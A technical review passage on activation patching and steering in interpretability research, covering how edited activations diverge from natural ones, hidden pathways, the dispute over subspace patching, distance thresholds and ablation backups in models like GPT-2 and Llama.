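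If $M$ has this form, patching exchanges one allowed value for another, so the result stays in $M$. Conversely, suppose $M$ is patch-closed, and let $t_1, \dots, t_d$ be any allowed values. We start with a member whose first coordinate is $t_1$, copy in the second coordinate from a member where it equals $t_2$, and so on. Every result stays in $M$, and the last is $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$, so $M$ contains every combination of allowed values. If $M$ is also convex, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

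Patching is therefore guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if each part can take any of its values regardless of the others. Features of text are rarely that independent. If Rome never occurs without Italy, swapping only the Italy part can produce an activation that represents Rome without Italy. The theorem applies to whichever coordinates the researcher patches, so rotating them can create or remove the problem. For example, patching keeps points inside a square when the coordinates run parallel to its sides, but can move them outside when the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees.

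Replacing a whole activation vector can still produce a combination of activations that the network does not produce by itself. The new vector comes from a real prompt, but the activations at other token positions still come from the original one. If we join the vectors at all positions into one long vector, the patch replaces only part of it, and the result may be new.

The theorem guarantees that some mixture leaves the set, but not that it goes far or that later layers respond to it unusually.

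### Measured divergence

Grant and colleagues also compared edited activations with natural ones for three methods:

| Method | Where | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the difference between two conditions' mean activations | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, 4 token positions each |
| Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 vectors |
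| Distributed alignment search | A 7-billion-parameter language model | 1,000 vectors |

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. For two samples of $N$ activations each, it pairs every natural activation $h_i$ with an edited one and finds the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest average distance:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\|h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\right\|$$

For each method, the approximate distance to natural activations, computed using all the dimensions, was larger than a baseline distance between two samples of natural activations. The baseline is necessary because two finite samples from the same distribution also differ.

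The SAE test replaced the activations entirely with their reconstructions, so dropping the reconstruction error was enough by itself to make the activations diverge from the network's own. The test isn't evidence about edits that keep the error.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) reports the same result using 50,000 activations and a different measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares two samples only by their means and covariances. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, SAE reconstructions were 1.99 from natural activations, while two natural samples were 0.22 apart. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60. Activations generated from pure noise by a model trained to imitate the natural distribution were closer to natural activations than the reconstructions were in both cases, at 0.53 and 5.93, although each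 reconstruction had started from a real activation.

None of these distances measures how much harm the divergence does. Moving every activation by 1 unit can give an earth mover's distance of 1, and so can moving 1% of them by 100 units. The first edit might go in a direction that later layers ignore, while the second might move a few activations far from any the network produces by itself. The accompanying plots show only the two directions of greatest variation, out of thousands. Grant and colleagues say that the results don't make the three methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

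They also used seven other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural activation. Another is the distance from an activation to a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours. This detects movement away from the surface but not overshooting along it. For example, if natural activations range from 0 to 5 along a line, clamping to 50 on the same line gives a distance of zero. A researcher who clamps latents should therefore also check the edited value against the range the latent takes on ordinary text.

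### Divergence that makes no difference

An activation can diverge from those the network produces by itself without changing anything later layers compute. Suppose the next step computes only the sum of two coordinates, and no input makes the second coordinate negative. Replacing (3, 1) with (5, −1) still leaves the sum at 4. The change, $v = (2, -2)$, is in the null-space of the weight matrix $W = (1 \;\; 1)$, meaning $Wv = 0$.

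Grant and colleagues extend this idea to non-linear computations. Let $\psi$ be the computation of interest, such as all the remaining layers, and let $X$ be a set of activations. The *behavioural null-space* contains the changes that never affect the result on $X$:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X\}$$

Unlike the null-space of a matrix, this set need not contain every multiple of its members. If $\psi(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 5)$ and $X$ runs from 0 to 3, adding 1 or 2 never changes the output, but adding 3 can. A harmless edit is therefore only weak evidence that a much larger edit in the same direction is also harmless. The set can also shrink when $X$ grows. If $X$ is extended to 4, adding 2 is no longer in the set, because it changes the output at $x = 4$.

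Whether a null change is harmless depends on the claim. In the sum example, it doesn't affect the claim that the next step outputs 4. But the sum is now $5 + (-1)$ instead of $3 + 1$, so the change would mislead someone who wanted to know how much each coordinate contributes. In a deeper network, a change could alter every layer in between but cancel out by the last one, which would make it harmless for claims about the answer but not for claims about how the network reaches it. Researchers sometimes make such a change deliberately, to test whether a direction is irrelevant.

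Breaking a correlation between two variables can also be harmless. For example, later layers might use only the sign of a coordinate $b$, which tends to be large when another coordinate $a$ is large. Copying a small positive $b$ into an activation with a large $a$ may produce a pair of values that never occurs naturally. The behaviour stays the same because $b$ is still positive, so the unnatural pair doesn't count against the claim that the network uses the sign of $b$.

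Grant and colleagues propose a test for people willing to treat null changes as harmless and all others as harmful. It finds the edited activation's nearest natural neighbours, fits a flat surface through them, and takes $v$ to be the part of the edited activation that lies off that surface. If adding $v$ to many natural activations barely changes the output, the test classifies the divergence as harmless. They warn that the test is only approximate and can miss effects that appear in other contexts. It also misses overshooting, because clamping far along a natural direction gives $v = 0$, which the test always classifies as harmless.

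### Which mechanisms an experiment can tell apart

Edits that keep activations close to the natural distribution may fail to distinguish two proposed mechanisms, because the mechanisms may differ only on activations that the network never produces by itself. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study which mechanisms a set of edits can distinguish. They call the states that the edits produce the experiment's "reachable set", whether or not a prompt could also produce those states.

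Take a component A whose output $a$ feeds a component B with output $b$. Normally $b = a$, and on the current prompt both are zero. Here are two hypotheses about the network's output:

$$y = a + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = a + b + a(b - a)$$

| Edit | State $(a, b)$ | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 2, let B recompute | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3, leave A alone | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
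| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | (2, 3) | 5 | 7 |

The extra term is zero whenever B recomputes normally or A keeps its original value. We therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses by patching one component at a time, however many values we try, but we can by patching both together.

If B takes its input only from A, then $b = a$ in every ordinary run, so the two hypotheses also agree on everything the unedited network does. Only a divergent activation can show how the output would combine $a$ and $b$ if they differed. Knowing this helps predict the effects of other edits, but it may be irrelevant to the network's ordinary behaviour.

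The number of hypotheses that single-component patching can't tell apart grows quickly with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues consider outputs that are polynomials of degree at most 3, with components that depend on each other linearly. For two components, these polynomials have 10 free coefficients, and single-component patching constrains 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% of the dimensions untested. For five components, it constrains 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% untested. Other kinds of dependence give different results. If one component applies a common kind of normalisation to another's output, the simplest interaction that single-component patching can miss has degree 5. If it applies a softmax (the function that attention heads use to turn scores into weights), single-component patching misses no interaction of finite degree.

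These results concern idealised connections. In trained networks, single-component patching gave some evidence, but it was weak. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, it could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses tested. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both components were patched as when only one was. This analysis was chosen after the data had been inspected, and it summarised each component's output by a single number.

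They also measured one interaction directly. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when A has the replacement value $u$ and B has the replacement value $v$, and let 0 stand for the original value of each. The change in B's effect when A changes is

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

The first hypothesis in the example predicts $5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$, and the second predicts $7 - (-2) - 3 + 0 = 6$. The calculation requires $Y(u, v)$ and $Y(u, 0)$, and single-component patching normally provides neither.

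The test used a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence about two people by supplying the right name. A was an attention head that is supposed to suppress the repeated name, and B was one that copies the other name to the output. In the median run, the root mean square of $T$ was 2.62% of B's typical effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4% of that effect. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive, as most of the control heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise.

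For these heads, reusing B's measured effect after changing A would cause little error on average. But B's output was fixed in every run used to compute $T$, at either its original value or a replacement. The experiment therefore didn't test whether A changes B's output, which is the role earlier work gave A.

### Training edits to stay close

The *counterfactual latent loss* is one remedy for divergence in distributed alignment search. After a swap, the simpler causal model predicts which values its variables should have. Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have those values to obtain a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, and then train the map to bring the edited activation $\hat{h}$ closer to it:

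$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\right\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}\right)$$

When they added a small amount of this loss to the usual training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the earth mover's distance fell and interchange accuracy stayed about the same. Few natural examples had exactly the right values, so they generated a suitable token sequence for each swap.

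They then tried a version that compares only the parts of the activation that the map assigns to causal variables, and used it without the usual loss. The data were artificial vectors with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. The distance along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007 with the new one, and accuracy did not fall (99.7% with the usual loss, 99.9% with the new one). The comparison somewhat favours the new loss on distance, because they kept the most accurate map trained with the usual loss but the map with the smallest distance trained with the new one.

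Maps trained with the new loss also worked better on classes they hadn't seen. Across 30 maps, accuracy on these classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the maps came from three kinds of training, which could have affected distance and accuracy separately, so this isn't strong evidence that divergence caused the lower accuracy.

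In the earlier small network with a hidden pathway, swapping the sum of the two hidden neurons from (2, 5) into (5, 0) gave (6, 1), which no input produces. The natural activations with a sum of 7 are (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and their average is (3.5, 3.5). The original loss would favour edits closer to that average, which would avoid the hidden pathway but also change the difference between the neurons. If the difference affects the output in some other way, the edit becomes fat-handed. The modified loss compares only the sum, which already matches, so it would leave (6, 1) unchanged.

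Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The loss also works only if the edit can be learned or adjusted, so it doesn't directly help someone using the fixed latents of an existing SAE.

Luo and colleagues instead correct the activation after the edit. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations. To correct a steered activation, they mix it half and half with noise and use the model to remove the noise. On 500 SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, as rated by a language model.

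Correcting an edited activation with a diffusion model is useful for claims about control. It is less suitable for claims about a particular feature, because the correction is a second edit with unknown content. The correction might partly undo the first edit, or add Italy because Italy usually accompanies Rome. The diffusion model also treats each token position separately, so it can't detect an unnatural combination of activations across positions.

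### Mahalanobis distance and the threshold of 2

A simpler safeguard is to flag edited activations that are too far from the natural ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For each component, the library estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of natural activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$:

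$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a - \mu)}$$

It flags the activation if $D$ is greater than 2. The paper describes this threshold as being in units of standard deviations, which is correct in one dimension. In $d$ dimensions, however, $D^2$ adds up $d$ squared deviations, each equal to 1 on average, so $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}$. Nothing in the formula divides by $\sqrt{d}$. For activations that follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, the rule would give these false alarms:

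| Dimensions | Natural activations with $D > 2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 94.7% |
| 4,096 | Practically all |

Activations in the paper's two reward models have 4,096 dimensions, and a typical natural activation has $D \approx 64$, so the rule as written would flag almost every activation, edited or not. It would not flag an activation replaced by the dataset average, which has $D = 0$ even though no natural activation resembles it.

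Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ would make the same threshold far too lenient. Natural activations would score very close to 1, and an edit would be flagged only if $D > 128$. To reach that value, an edit would have to move a typical activation about 111 standard deviations in one direction.

The library then calls a flagged edit "pernicious" if it changes the reward difference between two answers by at least 10% of its original size, and "harmless" otherwise. If the first step flags nearly everything, the second labels every important component as pernicious. The library marks a run as unreliable when more than 30% of components are labeled pernicious, so a model in which 20 of the 64 components really matter would fail. An edit with a small effect isn't necessarily harmless, since two abnormal effects can cancel. Nadaf's experiments don't test the rule.

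A better threshold would come from the data, for example the 99th percentile of $D$ on natural activations that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The estimate needs more than 4,096 activations, because otherwise $\Sigma$ has no inverse. For Gaussian activations, this threshold is about 65.6. An edit in a single direction would still have to move a typical activation by nearly 15 standard deviations to have an even chance of exceeding it, because $D$ also includes ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions. A researcher who knows which direction the edit changed can avoid most of this problem by comparing the new value with natural values along that direction, and by separately checking whether the new value occurs together with the features that the edit left unchanged.

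## Expected output through an unnatural route

Even a well-calibrated distance describes only the edited activation, not which parts of the network then produced the answer. An edit can produce the predicted output through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural activations. The reverse also happens when a normally inactive part takes over after an ablation and hides the effect of a component that the network uses.

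### A hidden pathway worked out by hand

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check on paper. An activation $x$ has four entries, which feed three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units. The network answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To change the answer from B to A, the edit adds the mean activation for A minus the mean for B, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

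| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

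The edit works in both cases, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural activations. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the edit had supplied whatever the network normally uses to recognise A.

In case 2, unit 1 has the same value, 0.25, as it does on one of the natural A activations, but it reaches that value by a different route. The weighted entries have to add up to more than 0.5 before unit 1 responds, and the first two contribute exactly 0.5. The rest comes from the fourth entry, a leftover from class B. That entry is always zero on natural A activations, and on natural B activations it never lifts unit 1 above its threshold, so the connection from the fourth entry to unit 1 affects the score only after the edit. Grant and colleagues count directions and subcircuits, as well as single units, as possible hidden pathways,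 so case 2 arguably has one too.

### Why projection doesn't isolate it

As a check, Grant and colleagues move each edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. Here the hull is the line segment $(t, 1 - t, 1, 0)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Both edited activations move to its midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where the score is 0 and the network outputs B. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence.

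The disappearance of the effect doesn't confirm that unit 3 was responsible, since the effect also disappears in case 2, where unit 3 was never active. The midpoint is the mean of class A, but this network doesn't classify it as A. It is the only point on the segment with a score of 0. Moving each edited activation to a nearest natural A activation would fail in the opposite way, because the answer would be A in both cases. A projection replaces one edit with another, so the output is evidence about the new activation and provides very little evidence about the route that the old one took.

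Changing the hidden units directly is more informative. If we hold unit 3 at zero, the score drops from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 but stays at 0.25 in case 2. Grant and colleagues also suggest comparing which ReLU units are on after an edit with the patterns that occur naturally. This comparison flags case 1, where only unit 3 is on, but not case 2, whose pattern matches that of a natural A activation. Neither check would detect the leftover fourth entry.

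### The same edit in another context

A hidden pathway can also make an edit behave well in one context and badly in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the example with a third class, C, and a number $c$ that depends on the context:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1$$

The network answers with the letter that has the largest output, and ties go to the earlier letter. After the edit in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $c - 0.5$. The network therefore answers A if $c$ is at most 0.75 and C if $c$ is larger.

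Without the edit, $u_3$ is zero and C can't win until $c$ passes 1.25. (Grant and colleagues put this threshold at 1, but at that point $y_C$ is only 0.) So for any $c$ between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited network gives an answer that none of the natural A or B activations would produce. The edit in case 2 doesn't have this problem because it leaves unit 3 off.

A researcher who tested only $c = 0$ would report a clean switch from B to A. Testing more contexts would help, but nobody can test all of them, as Grant and colleagues say. A hidden pathway can therefore matter even to someone who doesn't care about natural mechanisms and only wants the edit to keep working.

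### The dispute over subspace patching

A search for edits that produce the expected output can select ones that act through hidden pathways. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that gives the predicted answer when swapped between prompts, but its objective doesn't favour directions the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can succeed by combining two directions that each play no part in the task.

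Patching along a unit-length direction $v$ changes the base activation to

$$h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

A patch along $v$ changes the answer as intended only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and the output is sensitive to $v$. Different parts of the direction can supply these two properties. One part can be *disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the prompts but nothing later in the network uses it. The other part can be *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but hardly varies on real inputs. The difference between the prompts along the disconnected part then determines how far the patch moves the dormant part.

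Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero in every ordinary run, so only $h_3$ affects the result. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching $h_3$ alone gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $4 + 1 = 5$. Both patches produce the expected output, but the second does so by making $h_2$ nonzero, which never happens without patching.

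Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on prompts like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Its hidden activation has 3,072 entries and its output has 768, so the hidden activation has at least 2,304 dimensions of disconnected directions, which can't affect the output.

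They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name.

| What they patched | MLP hidden activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
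| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping a single direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of that effect depended on the "disconnected" part of the direction, which cannot influence the output. (For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that three of the name-copying heads don't read.) The test prompts used new names and templates, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

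The same happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. They found a direction that made a prompt about one landmark give the city of another, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a small permanent change in the MLP's weights, which would explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

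One objection that Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) raise in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* is that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a good direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But the $h_3$ direction overlaps with combinations of $h_2$ and $h_3$ that cancel in the output, and removing this overlap leaves only 20% of the patch's effect.

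The objection is right about the toy network, though not quite for the reason given in the reply. The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. According to the reply, Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. Rescaling leaves both directions with 100% of their effect, so the reply is wrong that it makes the result for $h_3$ even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the good direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction take the role of $h_3$. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

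Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as roughly a 50% reduction in logit difference. That is true, but the average difference on this task is about 3.5 logits. A 47% reduction from there takes the odds from around 33 to 1 to around 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues note that three such components would be enough to change the answer.

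The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This shows only that some direction makes the network return the source prompt's answer, which isn't surprising with thousands of dimensions to choose from.

The two sides agree about the central phenomenon more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got nearly the same results, with interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They expect the effect to be common in MLPs that sit between two communicating components. But they reject the word "illusion" because they see these cases as facts about the geometry of representations. Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, in which Makelov, Lange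 and colleagues (2024) keep the word. In that version, they add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, and acknowledge that they argue for its prevalence without proving it. They recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and doing further checks on what the direction does.

Specifying the claim resolves much of the disagreement. The direction in the MLP supports an edit claim and could support a modest control claim, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 ordinarily uses this MLP to pass on name position. The best evidence against that last claim is the −8% from patching the whole MLP, which doesn't depend on how one splits up the direction. The MLP could still contain two real contributions that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would happen to contain such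 a pair. The result with random weights makes this even less plausible.

The toy network also shows that picking the patch closer to the natural activations can mean picking the wrong one. Those activations all have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The good patch, $(1, 0, 5)$, is 2.83 away from the nearest of them, while the misleading patch, $(3, 2, 1)$, is 2.45 away.

### Telling sound successes from misleading ones

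In an ordinary network, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore exactly zero on all those prompts, and the network's answers don't change. After an edit, however, it may fire and push the answer one way or the other.

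Liu and Chen tested every edit with the planted pathways on and off. An edit's success is misleading if it gives the predicted answer only when the pathways are on. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". They made about 1.4 million edits in total, using methods including whole-activation patches, mean differences of various strengths, and distributed alignment search.

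They then scored several detectors on how well each ranked misleading successes above sound ones. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Each range below covers four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Silence neurons that are normally inactive | Clamp neurons to their natural range | Clamp after projecting onto natural combinations |
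|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Extra input to one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Extra input to 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from the natural distribution was poor at distinguishing misleading successes from sound ones. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 for every model and every kind of pathway, so misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than sound ones, as in the toy network. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, whereas a sound success often needs a larger one. Scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task, and those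 for the harmlessness test that Grant and colleagues proposed ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. Distance was better at finding the edits that relied mostly on planted pathways among all edits, including those that failed. It may therefore be of some use for spotting disruptive edits, but not for deciding which successes to trust.

The detectors that worked measure what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen recorded the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then reran the edited network with every neuron clamped to its range and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. In Grant and colleagues' example, clamping would set unit 3 to zero and expose case 1.

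Three rows of the table favor this method because clamping a planted silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen define a misleading success. They therefore call these rows a sanity check. The last row is the real test because only the *combination* of neuron values is unnatural. It resembles case 2, where unit 1 has an ordinary value for an unusual reason. Clamping alone scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting each layer's activity onto nearby natural combinations before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models, but the method was still no better than guessing on Qwen's pronoun task. Small differences between detectors are weak evidence, since repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some scores by as much as 0.21.

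Liu and Chen also confirmed that optimisation finds hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, they ran distributed alignment search on networks with planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. In 81 to 100% of its successes, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. These edits were made in the residual stream, so patching at a bottleneck is not enough to prevent the problem. Information can't bypass the edit at that position, but later layers can still respond to the edited activation in an unnatural way. Even with directions learned *before* the pathways were planted, stretching the edit by up to four times often activated the pathways. Clamping latents to several times their maximum may carry the same risk.

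In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with the more visible planted pathways, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes dominated by those pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the real signal, most of the remaining successes still used planted pathways, even with the penalty.

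Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones occur, so Liu and Chen also applied the range clamp to unmodified networks. For ordinary patches, mean differences and unrestricted distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their range. Searches in Qwen that excluded the most important directions were the exception. When only the largest direction of variation was excluded, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. None of the 2,232 successes from equivalent searches in the larger Pythia model did, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that an unexpected success can simply mean the real signal is spread over more directions than the researcher assumed.

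These low rates are reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons outside their range. In the networks with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94% of misleading successes of the visible kinds, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the last token position. None of the edits used an SAE, so it is still unknown how often error-kept edits succeed through hidden pathways.

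### When an ablation hides a real cause

Suppose a network's preference for the right answer is the sum of two components' outputs. The main component outputs $m$, which is normally 1, and a later component outputs $\text{ReLU}(1 - m)$, so the sum is normally $1 + 0$. If we ablate the main component, setting $m$ to 0, the sum becomes $0 + 1$, and the ablation appears to have no effect. If we also hold the later component at its original value of 0, the sum falls to 0.

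The backup is also a hidden pathway, but it preserves the original answer instead of producing a new one, so the researcher misses a real cause. In 2023, McGrath and others reported this kind of compensation in large language models and called it the Hydra effect.

Ablation can understate a component's role even when nothing compensates. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) considers components whose contributions simply add up, with the sign of the sum deciding the answer. Let two components each contribute −0.5 on prompt B and 1 on prompt A:

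| Edit to the run on prompt B | Contributions | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch one component from prompt A | 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Ablate one component | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate both | 0, 0 | 0 | Neither |

Patching either component changes the answer but ablating either one does not, so each component would look decisive to someone who only patched and dispensable to someone who only ablated. If a component contributes $c_A$ on prompt A and $c_B$ on prompt B, patching changes the sum by $c_A - c_B$ and ablation changes it by $-c_B$, so the size of one change does not bound the size of the other. Khemais ablates by editing weights, but proves that for a single component this is the same as writing the ablated value into its activation. The two results differ because of the value written, since a patch adds evidence for A and an ablation only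 removes evidence for B.

This kind of redundancy is easier to detect than a backup. Ablating one component halves the preference for B, from −1 to −0.5, so a researcher measuring the logit difference would see an effect even though the answer stayed the same. With a perfect backup, neither the answer nor the logit difference changes.

Khemais found the same disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. The input is a list of keys and values, followed by a marker and a token. With marker A, the token is the key to look up. With marker B, the token stands for another key, and the network has to translate it before the lookup. Patching the output of one MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, and typically moved the network's preference between answers slightly past its value on the source prompt. Ablating the same output still left 57% of answers correct, so the MLP matters,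 but far less than the patching result suggests.

Ablating more components at once to deal with backups can give confusing results, as it did in another of Khemais's networks. With one attention head removed, the network got 93% of the marker A prompts wrong by translating the token when it shouldn't have. Removing the MLP in the same layer as well reversed the error. The network now got 99.7% of the marker A prompts right, but it took the token at face value on 97.7% of the marker B prompts, where it should have translated it. Removing a head also changes the input to the MLP after it, which the additive theory doesn't account for. Across 39 combinations of removed components, the theory's predictions tended to be worse where this kind of interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

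If zeroing the Rome latent leaves the answer at "Rome", the researcher can't yet conclude that the network doesn't use the Rome feature. Freezing every later component would rule out backups, but it would also block the ordinary routes by which the feature might affect the answer. It's better to freeze only the suspected backups, if the researcher knows where they are. Otherwise, the researcher could let later neurons respond to the edit but clamp their activations to the range seen on ordinary prompts. If the answer then changes, a backup likely explains the earlier result, though Liu and Chen warn that clamping can itself trigger further compensation. If the answer stays the same, a backup could still be working within its neurons' normal range.

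## Claims drawn from replacement models and feature steering

One latent rarely explains an answer by itself, so researchers also use reconstructions to map circuits, which are sets of latents and the connections through which they affect one another. A map that omits the reconstruction error describes a network that computes something different from the original, but including the error adds a part that nobody can explain.

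### Error terms in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues included it. They rewrote Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, as a graph in which every latent and every error vector is a node. They kept the nodes whose estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb exceeded a threshold. To score the resulting circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

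$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full network, and $\emptyset$ is the network with every node at its average.

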